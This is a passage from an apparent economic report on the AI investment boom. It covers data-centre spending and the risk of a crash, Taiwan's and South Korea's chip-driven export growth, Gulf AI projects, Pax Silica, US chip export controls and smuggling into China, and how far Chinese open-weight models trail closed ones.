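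American pay and benefits come to roughly $15 trillion a year, so $3.55 trillion is nearly a quarter of that. If AI replaces a lot of paid work, companies could afford this even without much economic growth. If AI mainly helps people do their existing jobs a little faster, as in Acemoglu's estimate, it is hard to see who would pay. Business Standard's *Global AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion to justify data centres* reports that Bain's lead author, David Crawford, thinks funding the build-out sustainably requires about one extra percentage point of global growth a year. That is more than Aghion and Bunel's main estimate for the United States and about eight times Acemoglu's.

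### The optimists' case

So far, AI revenue has grown much faster than any of these targets requires. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue was roughly $30 billion at the end of 2025 and more than tripled in about the next seven months. Todd found that forecasters had mostly underestimated revenue. Growth tends to slow as companies get larger, but a company that has been tripling its sales can slow down a lot and still reach $2 trillion. Brown's "very unlikely" therefore seems too pessimistic, though Bain's $6 trillion looks out of reach without products that barely exist yet, such as capable factory robots.

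Nvidia, the most important supplier, is also very profitable, unlike many companies in the dot-com boom. NDTV cites estimates that Nvidia will earn $239 billion on sales of $410 billion in its current financial year. In September its shares cost 16 times expected profits, about half their average over the previous four years. This suggests that investors doubt the profits will last, since they come largely from other companies' capital expenditure.

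Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work backwards from AI investment to the boom that would justify it. In their scenarios, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030 and makes up 8% to 39% of the economy. The lower end is plausible. But the method only shows what investors would have to believe if they are rational, and those beliefs could be wrong, as the high hopes of railway investors were in the 1870s.

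### What a fall would do to the American economy

The direct effect of less construction would be fairly small, because so much of the equipment comes from abroad. Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics estimates that a 10% annual drop in AI spending would take around 0.1 percentage points off American growth. Subtracting imports from a 10% cut in Furman's spending total gives a similar loss, about 0.07% of GDP.

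The stock market matters more. American households and other investors held $63 trillion of shares and mutual funds in the second quarter of 2026, nearly double the figure at the end of 2022. Brown thinks a 20% fall in share prices would turn the stock market's 0.5-percentage-point boost to growth into a drag of the same size. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, gets a similar result by assuming that people spend about two cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose. A $10 trillion loss would then cut consumption by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP.

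In Furman's simulation, a reversal of the boom has a smaller effect still, taking about half a percentage point off the next year's growth. None of these figures alone implies a recession in an economy that grows by 2% a year or more. IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres* quotes Van Nieuwerburgh's view that the country would already be in recession without data centres, but the estimates that subtract imports do not support this claim.

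Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned in August that the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index could lose up to half its value if AI spending doesn't pay off. Chip shares had fallen 19% from their June peak by mid-September, when calls to slow AI development cut short a recovery.

A fall in AI investment would also help some buyers and borrowers. Import prices for computers, their accessories and chips, which rose 20% in the year to August 2026, would probably fall. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, has named hyperscalers' borrowing as one reason for high long-term interest rates, so a drop in that borrowing could make mortgages cheaper. Companies that use AI might also get computing power cheaply.

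### How the losses would reach other countries

Foreigners own a large share of the American stock market. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a crash as severe as the dot-com one would cost American households about $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion, or about a fifth of the rest of the world's GDP. A Dutch pension fund or a Japanese saver with an ordinary global index fund has a lot of money in a few American technology companies, perhaps without having chosen to bet on AI. American consumers who felt poorer would also buy fewer imported cars and take fewer holidays abroad.

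Lenders would suffer if tenants left or failed. Van Nieuwerburgh expects that hyperscalers needing less capacity would give up leased data centres before the ones they own, which would hit the most indebted properties first. Smaller cloud companies are a more immediate danger. In late July 2026, insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, cost about 8.55% a year of the amount insured. If creditors recover 40% of what they are owed after a default, that price implies an annual default rate of about 14% (8.55 ÷ 0.6) and a 51% chance of default within five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking the risk.

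Insurers and pension funds are among the lenders to data centres, and outsiders often can't tell how much each has at stake. In *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees of the Bank for International Settlements still judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate. The Bank of England sounded more worried in its November Financial Stability Report. According to Reuters, it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that this makes stress in one area more likely to spread. It also found share prices "stretched" on some measures, even after recent falls.

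Suppliers in Asia would lose orders almost immediately. If American spending on data centres and their equipment halved, from $840 billion to $420 billion, and imports accounted for three quarters of the cut, foreign suppliers would lose $315 billion of sales a year and American producers about $105 billion. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the advanced chips and memory, would lose the most relative to the size of their economies.

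The IMF has tried to combine several of these effects. In January 2026 it estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would cut global growth that year from 3.3% to 2.9%, which would be a slowdown but not a global recession. The hyperscalers have since roughly doubled their annual spending and borrowed much more, so the same percentage fall in share prices would probably do more damage now.

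## Taiwan, South Korea and the Gulf states: selling chips, energy and capital

Economists subtract imported servers from American GDP, but the same servers count towards growth in the countries that make them. Taiwan's economy grew by 8.76% in 2025, and in November 2026 its statistics office forecast growth of 13.28% for 2026 (Chan, 2026, *Taiwan's economy expected to grow at its fastest rate*). That would be Taiwan's fastest growth since 1978, although it has no leading AI laboratory. South Korea is also having an export boom. The Gulf states don't make advanced chips, so they are trying to enter the AI business by supplying energy, land and money.

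### How much of Taiwan's growth comes from AI

Besides TSMC, Taiwan is home to Foxconn, the world's largest assembler of servers. Electronic components and information and communications products made up nearly 80% of Taiwan's exports in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Singaporean bank DBS, cited in UA.News' *DBS maintains Taiwan GDP growth forecast at 11.6% this year*. These categories also include ordinary laptops and phone chips, so AI's share of exports is smaller.

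National accounts don't list AI separately, so the closest official figure is for trade. In the third quarter of 2025 Taiwan's economy was 8.21% larger than a year earlier, and external trade contributed 7.57 percentage points of that, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. This is 92% of growth, coincidentally the same percentage as Furman's early figure for the United States, but Taiwan's figure is net of imports. The head of the statistics office attributed the strong result mainly to American hyperscalers' spending on AI hardware.

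By 2026 the boom had spread beyond trade. Academia Sinica (2026), Taiwan's national research academy, forecast in July that net exports would contribute 5.13 percentage points of that year's growth and domestic demand 5.03. AI was also raising domestic demand, as chipmakers bought machinery to expand, much of it from abroad, and households spent some of their stock-market gains. In the third quarter investment rose by 26.74% and imports grew almost as fast as exports, according to RTTNews' *Taiwan GDP Growth Revised Higher In Q3* (2026). Net exports alone therefore understate what AI demand adds to growth.

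Changes in the official forecast give another rough measure of AI's contribution to growth. In November 2025 the statistics office expected growth of 3.54% in 2026, almost ten points less than it expects now. Hung and Kao (2026), in *Taiwan hikes 2026 economic growth forecast to 7.7% on AI demand*, report that the office made its first large upgrade because cloud companies had sharply raised their AI spending. The office gave similar reasons for later upgrades. Unexpected demand for AI hardware probably explains most of Taiwan's growth in 2026, and the original forecast already allowed for some AI demand.

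### Why South Korea's exports doubled and its GDP did not

South Korean companies, mainly Samsung and SK Hynix, sell the memory that AI processors need. The country's exports in November 2026 were worth $121.64 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. Chips made up 51.8% of the total. Their share was 28.3% in November 2025, when the boom was already under way, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's export figures hit record high for six consecutive months* (2025).

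| | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2025 | 8.76% | About 1% |
| GDP growth, 2026 (forecast) | 13.28% | 3.9% |
| GDP growth, 2027 (forecast) | 6.51% | 4.1% |
| Rise in the value of goods exports, 2026 | 47.7% (January to October) | 64% (January to November) |
| Technology's share of exports, first nine months of 2026 | Nearly 80% (electronics and communications products) | 42% (chips only) |

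The 2025 growth rate and the 42% come from Ekonomist's *Güney Kore'den tarihi rekor* (2026), which also reports that chips averaged only 20% of South Korean exports over the past five years.

According to Soha's *Không phải Mỹ hay Trung Quốc* (2026), chips accounted for about $45.7 billion of the $60.9 billion rise in November's exports. Computers, a category that includes storage drives for data centres, added roughly $5.7 billion. Together they made up 84% of the increase. Some of the chips went into phones and cars, but the trade ministry attributed the surge mainly to data centres and higher memory prices.

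Those prices help explain why GDP is growing by less than 4% while exports are doubling. Statisticians measure GDP growth at constant prices. If a memory chip sold for $100 last year and an identical one sells for $250 now, exports rise by $150 but real GDP does not change. As Soha notes, the official export figures don't show how much of the rise came from prices rather than quantities. Taiwan's figures give a better idea. The value of its goods exports is forecast to rise by about 47% in 2026, but the volume of its exports of goods and services by only 24%, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán prevé un crecimiento del PIB del 13,28 % en 2026* (2026).

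Higher memory prices still make South Korea richer, because the same chips now pay for more imported oil and machinery. Companies can pay larger bonuses and the government collects more tax. But if prices fall back, as they have after earlier booms, the extra income will disappear even if every factory keeps running at full capacity.

### Few customers and one large industry

Taiwan's export orders reached almost $124 billion in October 2026, up 78.3% from a year earlier, and orders from the United States grew by 96.3% (Wagner, 2026, *Taiwan erwartet durch KI-Boom stärkstes Wachstum seit fast 50 Jahren*). A few cloud companies account for much of that growth. Lu Cheng-tao, chief economist at President Capital Management, sees no major problem in current orders but thinks buying could very likely change in the first half of 2027. The statistics office is more confident, partly because large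 customers have signed multi-year supply agreements. Those agreements should protect Taiwan from a brief dip in demand but would help less in a crash, because customers short of cash would try to renegotiate.

South Korea's customers are more varied. In November it sold $30.62 billion of goods to China and $26.22 billion to the United States, and both figures had more than doubled. Selling to both protects it against a downturn in one country but exposes it to conflict between the two. Park Sang-hyun of iM Securities told Reuters that only a sharp slowdown in AI investment or a serious escalation of the American–Chinese technology dispute would be likely to disrupt chip exports much (The Straits Times, *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom*, 2026).

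Some workers have gained much more than others. Taiwan's electronics industry employs about 1 million of the country's 11 million workers, and early in the boom older industries were still putting staff on furlough, Focus Taiwan reported. Conditions in older industries have since improved somewhat, and Standard Chartered finds that exports of metals, minerals and plastics are now growing at double-digit rates, as reported in UA.News' *Standard Chartered raises Taiwan GDP growth forecast to 12.8%*. Households that own shares have benefited from Taiwanese share prices, which had risen by about 70% in 2026 by the time of the DBS forecast.

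South Korea's other industries are growing, but more slowly. Excluding chips and computers, its exports rose by about 22% in November, although car exports fell by 2.8%. The Bank of Korea says it is uncertain how much the chip boom will increase domestic spending. It raised its interest rate to 3.25% in November to contain inflation, so a restaurant owner with a loan may pay more interest because of the boom without selling more meals.

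An export boom can also hurt other exporters by pushing up the local currency. Chipmakers earn US dollars and use some of them to buy won or Taiwan dollars to pay wages and taxes. Suppose a Taiwanese firm sells a machine tool for $100,000, and the exchange rate moves from 32 Taiwan dollars per US dollar to 29. The firm's revenue from the sale falls from 3.2 million Taiwan dollars to 2.9 million, while the wages it pays stay the same. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the effect of natural gas exports on Dutch manufacturing. Investing some of the export earnings abroad reduces the upward pressure on the currency.

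American tariffs could widen the same gap. Buyers of TSMC's most advanced chips have almost no other supplier, so they would probably pay most of a tariff themselves, whereas a maker of steel or car parts has many competitors and may have to cut its price. In November 2025 South Korea's steel exports were 15.9% lower than a year earlier, under pressure from tariffs and a worldwide glut, while its chip exports were 38.6% higher. Taiwanese officials said in February 2026 that a trade deal with the United States had removed uncertainty for chip firms, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's GDP growth forecast raised to 7.71% for 2026* (2026). By November Taiwan's statistics office again listed American tariff policy among the risks.

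The military danger is far larger than any of these. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. A blockade would interrupt goods exports worth about $940 billion a year, and data-centre projects around the world would soon run short of processors. That gives other governments a strong reason to protect Taiwan, but also a reason to want chip factories elsewhere, such as the ones TSMC is building in Arizona. Each new factory abroad reduces the harm a blockade would do to other countries, which slightly weakens their reason to protect Taiwan.

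### What the Gulf states offer and what they get

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar want income that doesn't depend on oil and gas. They have everything they need to build data centres quickly except the chips, which they can import only with American approval.

Selling electricity to data centres would not replace much oil income. At an assumed price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, supplying a one-gigawatt site would bring in about $440 million a year. The computers and buildings for such a site cost around $30 billion in the UAE. If they earned a 10% return, their owners would make $3 billion a year, nearly seven times the income from electricity. This is a good reason for a Gulf state to own a share of the data centre, although it would also share the loss if the chips became obsolete or the tenants left.

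Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund backs Humain, the kingdom's main AI company. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from foreign and local investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At the UAE's cost per gigawatt, the full plan would cost about $180 billion, so this first round would pay for less than 2% of it. Qatar takes part mainly by investing in data centres.

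Gulf sovereign wealth funds also finance AI infrastructure in the United States. This gives them a share of the profits from data centres outside the Gulf, but it adds to the risk they take at home. A fall in demand for AI would reduce the value of their American investments while their own data centres lost customers.

### Stargate UAE

The UAE's largest project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati and US governments announced during President Trump's 2025 visit. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese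 investment company SoftBank are partners.

In return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. The deal gives the United States a long-term customer as well as investment, because the UAE will need new chips every few years and, once it relies on American chips and partners, would find it expensive to go back to Chinese suppliers.

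The campus will also heavily strain the power system. At full capacity, its electricity use could equal a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

War with Iran began in February 2026. After American and Israeli airstrikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked.

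Construction seems to have continued. Greg Jasmin of Khazna, the company building the campus, said in August that the war had not delayed deliveries, because hundreds of pieces of equipment were already in storage on site. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed by then. Jasmin has a commercial reason to reassure customers, but in late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still reported that these first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned campus, were expected to open in 2026.

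Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the other four gigawatts, and four of them said it would now probably spread the data centres across the country. Officials are considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the details.

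Spreading the data centres out makes it harder to destroy them all at once, but each site needs its own power connection, cooling and protection. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would add to costs or delays. Even if they add little, lenders and insurers may charge more for projects within range of Iranian missiles, which would offset some of the savings from cheap energy.

### Pax Silica

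Pax Silica is an American-led partnership that aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its declaration in Washington in December 2025. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, and India, Germany and the European Union have signed since. By August it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. Taiwan took part in the first summit but has not signed.

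In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025), the members promise to cooperate on investment, reduce "excessive dependencies" on unreliable suppliers and protect sensitive technology from foreign control. They also want to coordinate against dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices). The declaration does not mention China or set any budget, target or deadline. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls it a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies.

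A separate AI Opportunity Statement had 35 signatories by August. They commit to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The statement could matter more than the supply-chain text if a government later wants tighter safety rules and its partners object.

China refines about 80% of the world's rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026) argues that the real aim of the Pax Silica partnership is to end that kind of control. The United States has announced a $250 million fund for the partnership, less than 1% of the cost of one large AI campus. The main project so far is a planned 4,000-acre industrial zone in the Philippines, which local farmers' groups oppose because they fear losing land.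 Private companies would have to invest far more than the fund before Pax Silica could noticeably change where the world gets its minerals or chips.

### Do Pax Silica's members grow faster?

The Council of Economic Advisers reported in January 2026 that Pax Silica's members had grown by an average of 2.5% a year since the launch of ChatGPT, compared with 1.1% for the G7 group of large rich economies. It linked the members' faster growth to their "forward-looking view of AI and technology".

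Membership can't have caused the difference, because the figures end in the third quarter of 2025 and no country signed until December. The choice of members explains it better, since several of the countries that joined early were already growing quickly. Jacob Helberg, the American official who created the partnership, described it at CSIS, a Washington think tank, as a coalition of "the world’s most technologically advanced economies".

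The comparison is also poor because the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan are in both groups. The averages appear to count every country equally, giving Qatar the same weight as the United States. The United States produces more than half of the G7's output and grew by over 2% a year, so the G7's average weighted by size could be as low as 1.1% only if the other six economies had barely grown or had shrunk. Germany and Italy, two of the slower G7 economies, have since joined Pax Silica, which would lower its average if the Council repeated the calculation today.

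A fair test would compare the change in growth in countries that joined with the change in similar countries that didn't. One year of data is too little for that, but Taiwan and South Korea make a natural first comparison because both sell AI hardware. Between 2025 and 2026, growth should rise by about 2.9 percentage points in South Korea, a founding member, and by 4.5 points in Taiwan, which has not signed.

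## American chip export controls and China's response

Taiwan makes the most advanced AI chips, but the United States has a lot of influence over who may buy them. American companies design most of these chips, and American export law covers many foreign products made with American technology. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences, has used this law to limit China's supply of computing power.

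### From the first controls to the H200

The 2022 rules restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a 2024 statement that the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". But chips that help design weapons can also run shopping assistants, so the rules held back civilian AI as well.

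The 2022 limits applied only to chips that were fast and also exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia soon made versions with slower connections to keep selling to China. In 2023 BIS changed the limits to cover those versions. It also extended the restrictions to countries in the Middle East and to the foreign operations of Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

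In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, to its export controls. By then the aim of the controls had widened. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the new rules as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry.

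In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement for chip exports. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, eighteen allies could buy unlimited chips, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect to be refused licences. Every other country had a limit equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which it could raise to as much as double by making security commitments to the US government.

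Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security did not repeal it until November 2026. During those 18 months, data centres in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese companies.

The Trump administration also changed its mind several times about direct sales to China. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2023 limits, and that summer it let them resume. In August it proposed taking 15% of the revenue. In November it blocked the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's newest design. In December President Trump allowed sales of the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20, for a 25% fee on those sales. Officials saw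 this as a compromise between selling China the newest chips and selling it none, because they thought a complete ban would help Huawei, China's leading chip designer, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025).

The government collects the 25% as an import tariff. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for testing, incur the tariff there and then go on to China. At an assumed price of $30,000, the tariff on each chip would be $7,500. Critics argue that the arrangement breaks a law against charging fees for export licences, according to Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*.

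### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security now decides case by case whether a Chinese customer may buy the H200 or a comparable chip. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. Exports to China may not delay any American order, and China may receive no more than half as many units of a product as American customers do. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each batch. The bureau will almost certainly reject applications to export anything faster.

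Reuters reports that the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but many of them may never have arrived. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reports that Chinese officials told some technology companies in January that they would approve purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips only in special circumstances, such as university research.

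The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers remote access, in which a Chinese company uses chips in another country over the internet. Anyone supplying a data centre that will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s now needs a licence. Data centres that already exceed this limit have 90 days, until February 2027, to get a licence or drop the customers. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt. Separately, advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American.

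BIS may not have the legal power to do all of this. The agency used to advise that export law did not cover renting out computing power, and it supported a bill that would have changed the law, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore describes the rule as a notable claim of authority, so a court challenge seems possible.

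### Processing speed, memory and the number of experiments

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

$$\text{TPP} \approx 990 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$$

The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100. Chips qualify for case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000, and AMD's MI325X falls just under that threshold at about 20,900. The remote-access limit is a total of 12 million TPP, or roughly 750 H100s.

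Chips must also have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Bandwidth matters because a chip has to read a model's parameters from memory to produce each fragment of text. If it has to read 40 gigabytes each time, an H200, which can read 4,800 gigabytes a second, can do this at most 120 times a second. A chip with half the bandwidth can do it at most 60 times, however fast its processor is. The H20 had a slow processor but fast memory, so it was poor at training models and fairly good at answering users.

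A company with less compute can test fewer ideas and serve fewer customers. Suppose one lab has 100,000 H100s and its rival has 10,000, and each uses 60% of its chips to serve customers and the rest for experiments. If each experiment takes 1,000 chips for a month, the larger lab can run 480 experiments a year and the smaller one 48. A training run that needed all of the larger lab's chips for two months would take the smaller one 20 months, by which time the model would be out of date.

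More efficient software makes up part of the difference. If the smaller lab halved the compute each experiment needs, it could run 96 a year. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party finds that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot have all concentrated on models that need little compute. It also accuses Chinese developers of copying abilities from American models through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Distillation also saves compute, because another developer has already run the experiments.

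The shortage seems to be slowing Chinese developers down. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) cites an ABC News report that several of them are stretching the time between model releases from six months to a year or more. If the report is right, the gap between Chinese and American models should widen in 2027.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours strict controls, estimates that remote access supplies about 24% of China's AI compute in 2026 and smuggling about 22%, according to *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Mint. By this estimate, Chinese companies get nearly half their computing power through smuggling, which breaks the controls, or remote access, a legal way around them until November.

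Smuggling is hard to measure. Indictments and news investigations point to smuggled chips with the computing power of nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) also allows for undetected smuggling, and its central estimate is equivalent to 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Trade records suggest that smuggling is a large problem. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. According to the indictment, an American officer inspecting servers in a South-East Asian warehouse saw dummies bearing stickers taken from the real ones. The real servers, worth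 at least $510 million, had allegedly gone to China.

The United States had only eight such officers worldwide in 2025. It expects to have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long said there was no evidence of smuggling, but he told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he believes it happens. Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026) reports that three days earlier Nvidia had announced that foreign cloud companies renting out its chips must use software that verifies the chips' location.

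The remote-access rule is already having some effect. A day after it came into force, the data-centre operator Damac gave up its deposit on a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected China's total to reach 1.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and grow by 1.3 million in 2027, about half of it through remote access. Its researcher Tim Fist thinks the rule could cut remote access roughly in half, so China might add only about 1 million in 2027. But people in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that some small operators with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China than to look for new clients.

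These estimates also suggest that many of the 900,000 licensed chips haven't arrived or were weaker models. If they had all been H200s and reached China, they would make up more than half of the 1.7 million. Adding smuggling and remote access would then leave almost nothing for Huawei's chips or for anything Chinese companies bought before 2026.

### Huawei's chips and Chinese investment

Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could be around 1% by 2028, because Nvidia's output is growing fast. The Institute for Progress estimates Huawei's output at 1% to 2% of total American production.

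Huawei's chips are also much less powerful than Nvidia's. David Feith, who argues for strict controls, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's in a paper published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He thinks the difference could reach 17 times by 2027. One of Huawei's latest chips, the Ascend 950PR, is still slower than the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022.

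A developer can make up for slow chips by connecting more of them, though this takes more electricity, which the Chinese government subsidises. So far Huawei has not made enough chips to do this on the American scale. Its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

Huawei's chips are still good enough to train a strong model. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai) trained its 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 without any Nvidia hardware, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Huawei also says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early. Huawei hasn't delivered the chip yet, and finishing a design sooner doesn't give the company more factories or memory.

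The Chinese government was already directing companies to buy Chinese chips before it restricted H200 purchases. It also supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai through an $8 billion state fund and other programmes, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). DeepSeek has also reportedly raised over $7 billion from private investors in one funding round, and Moonshot about $2 billion, according to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* These sums are far smaller than the $800 billion that five American companies are likely to spend in 2026, although they exclude the large budgets of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

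China is also trying to get more out of the AI it has. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines than about building the most capable system. For example, the power company State Grid reportedly planned to spend about $1 billion in 2026 on 8,500 robots, including 5,000 robot dogs to inspect substations and power lines. This report comes from Chinese media by way of Observatory Agent Phenomenology, a weak source. A purchase plan also doesn't show how much work the robots do.

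### DeepSeek and cheap open-weight models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI had introduced its first model of this kind only four months earlier. R1 was open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its trained parameters and run it. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) reports that Nvidia's shares fell by almost 20% a few days later. The company lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day.

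When DeepSeek released R1, investors feared that efficient models would need far fewer chips, but nearly two years later this looks mistaken, since Nvidia expects record sales and American companies can't get enough compute. R1 did show that a Chinese company with limited hardware could follow the leaders within months, and it led other Chinese developers to release their own open-weight models.

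Many Chinese open-weight models are cheap. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5. Releasing a model's parameters may also make the chip shortage less of a problem for its developer. An American or Indonesian company that downloads the model runs it on its own chips, so the developer can gain users without having the compute to serve them. But the developer also gives up much of the revenue.

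Chinese models have gained users quickly. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models, their share of use rose from around 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, according to Bloomberg figures in Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic* (2026). OpenRouter probably attracts customers who compare prices, so Chinese models' share of all AI use is likely to be lower. These users also bring in little money. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that closed models took 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025.

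Some open models are too large for many users to run themselves. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the software foundation, recommends a set-up with at least 64 AI processors. A hospital that wants to keep patient data in its own building would probably have to choose a smaller model. The best open model that fits on a single processor scores 23 points below the leading closed one on a common index, a much larger gap than the headline comparisons suggest.

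### Measures of the gap

The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures how far open AI models trail closed ones by counting the days between each open model's release and that of the first closed model to score as well. He uses a fixed early version of an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis because the firm often changes the tests it includes. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's release. By 3 December 2026 the gap had grown to 93 days, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. It will keep growing daily until a better open model comes out.

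The gap is longer on other tests. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models were an average of four months behind on its general index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs.

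| Measure | Gap | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks (Raschka) | About 3 months | December 2026 |
| General index (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average | May 2026 |
| Length of tasks a model can complete (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | September 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Location of AI compute (Epoch AI) | United States 72%, China about 10% | Total since 2022 |
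| AI revenue (Epoch AI) | Six Chinese companies earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic | October 2026 |

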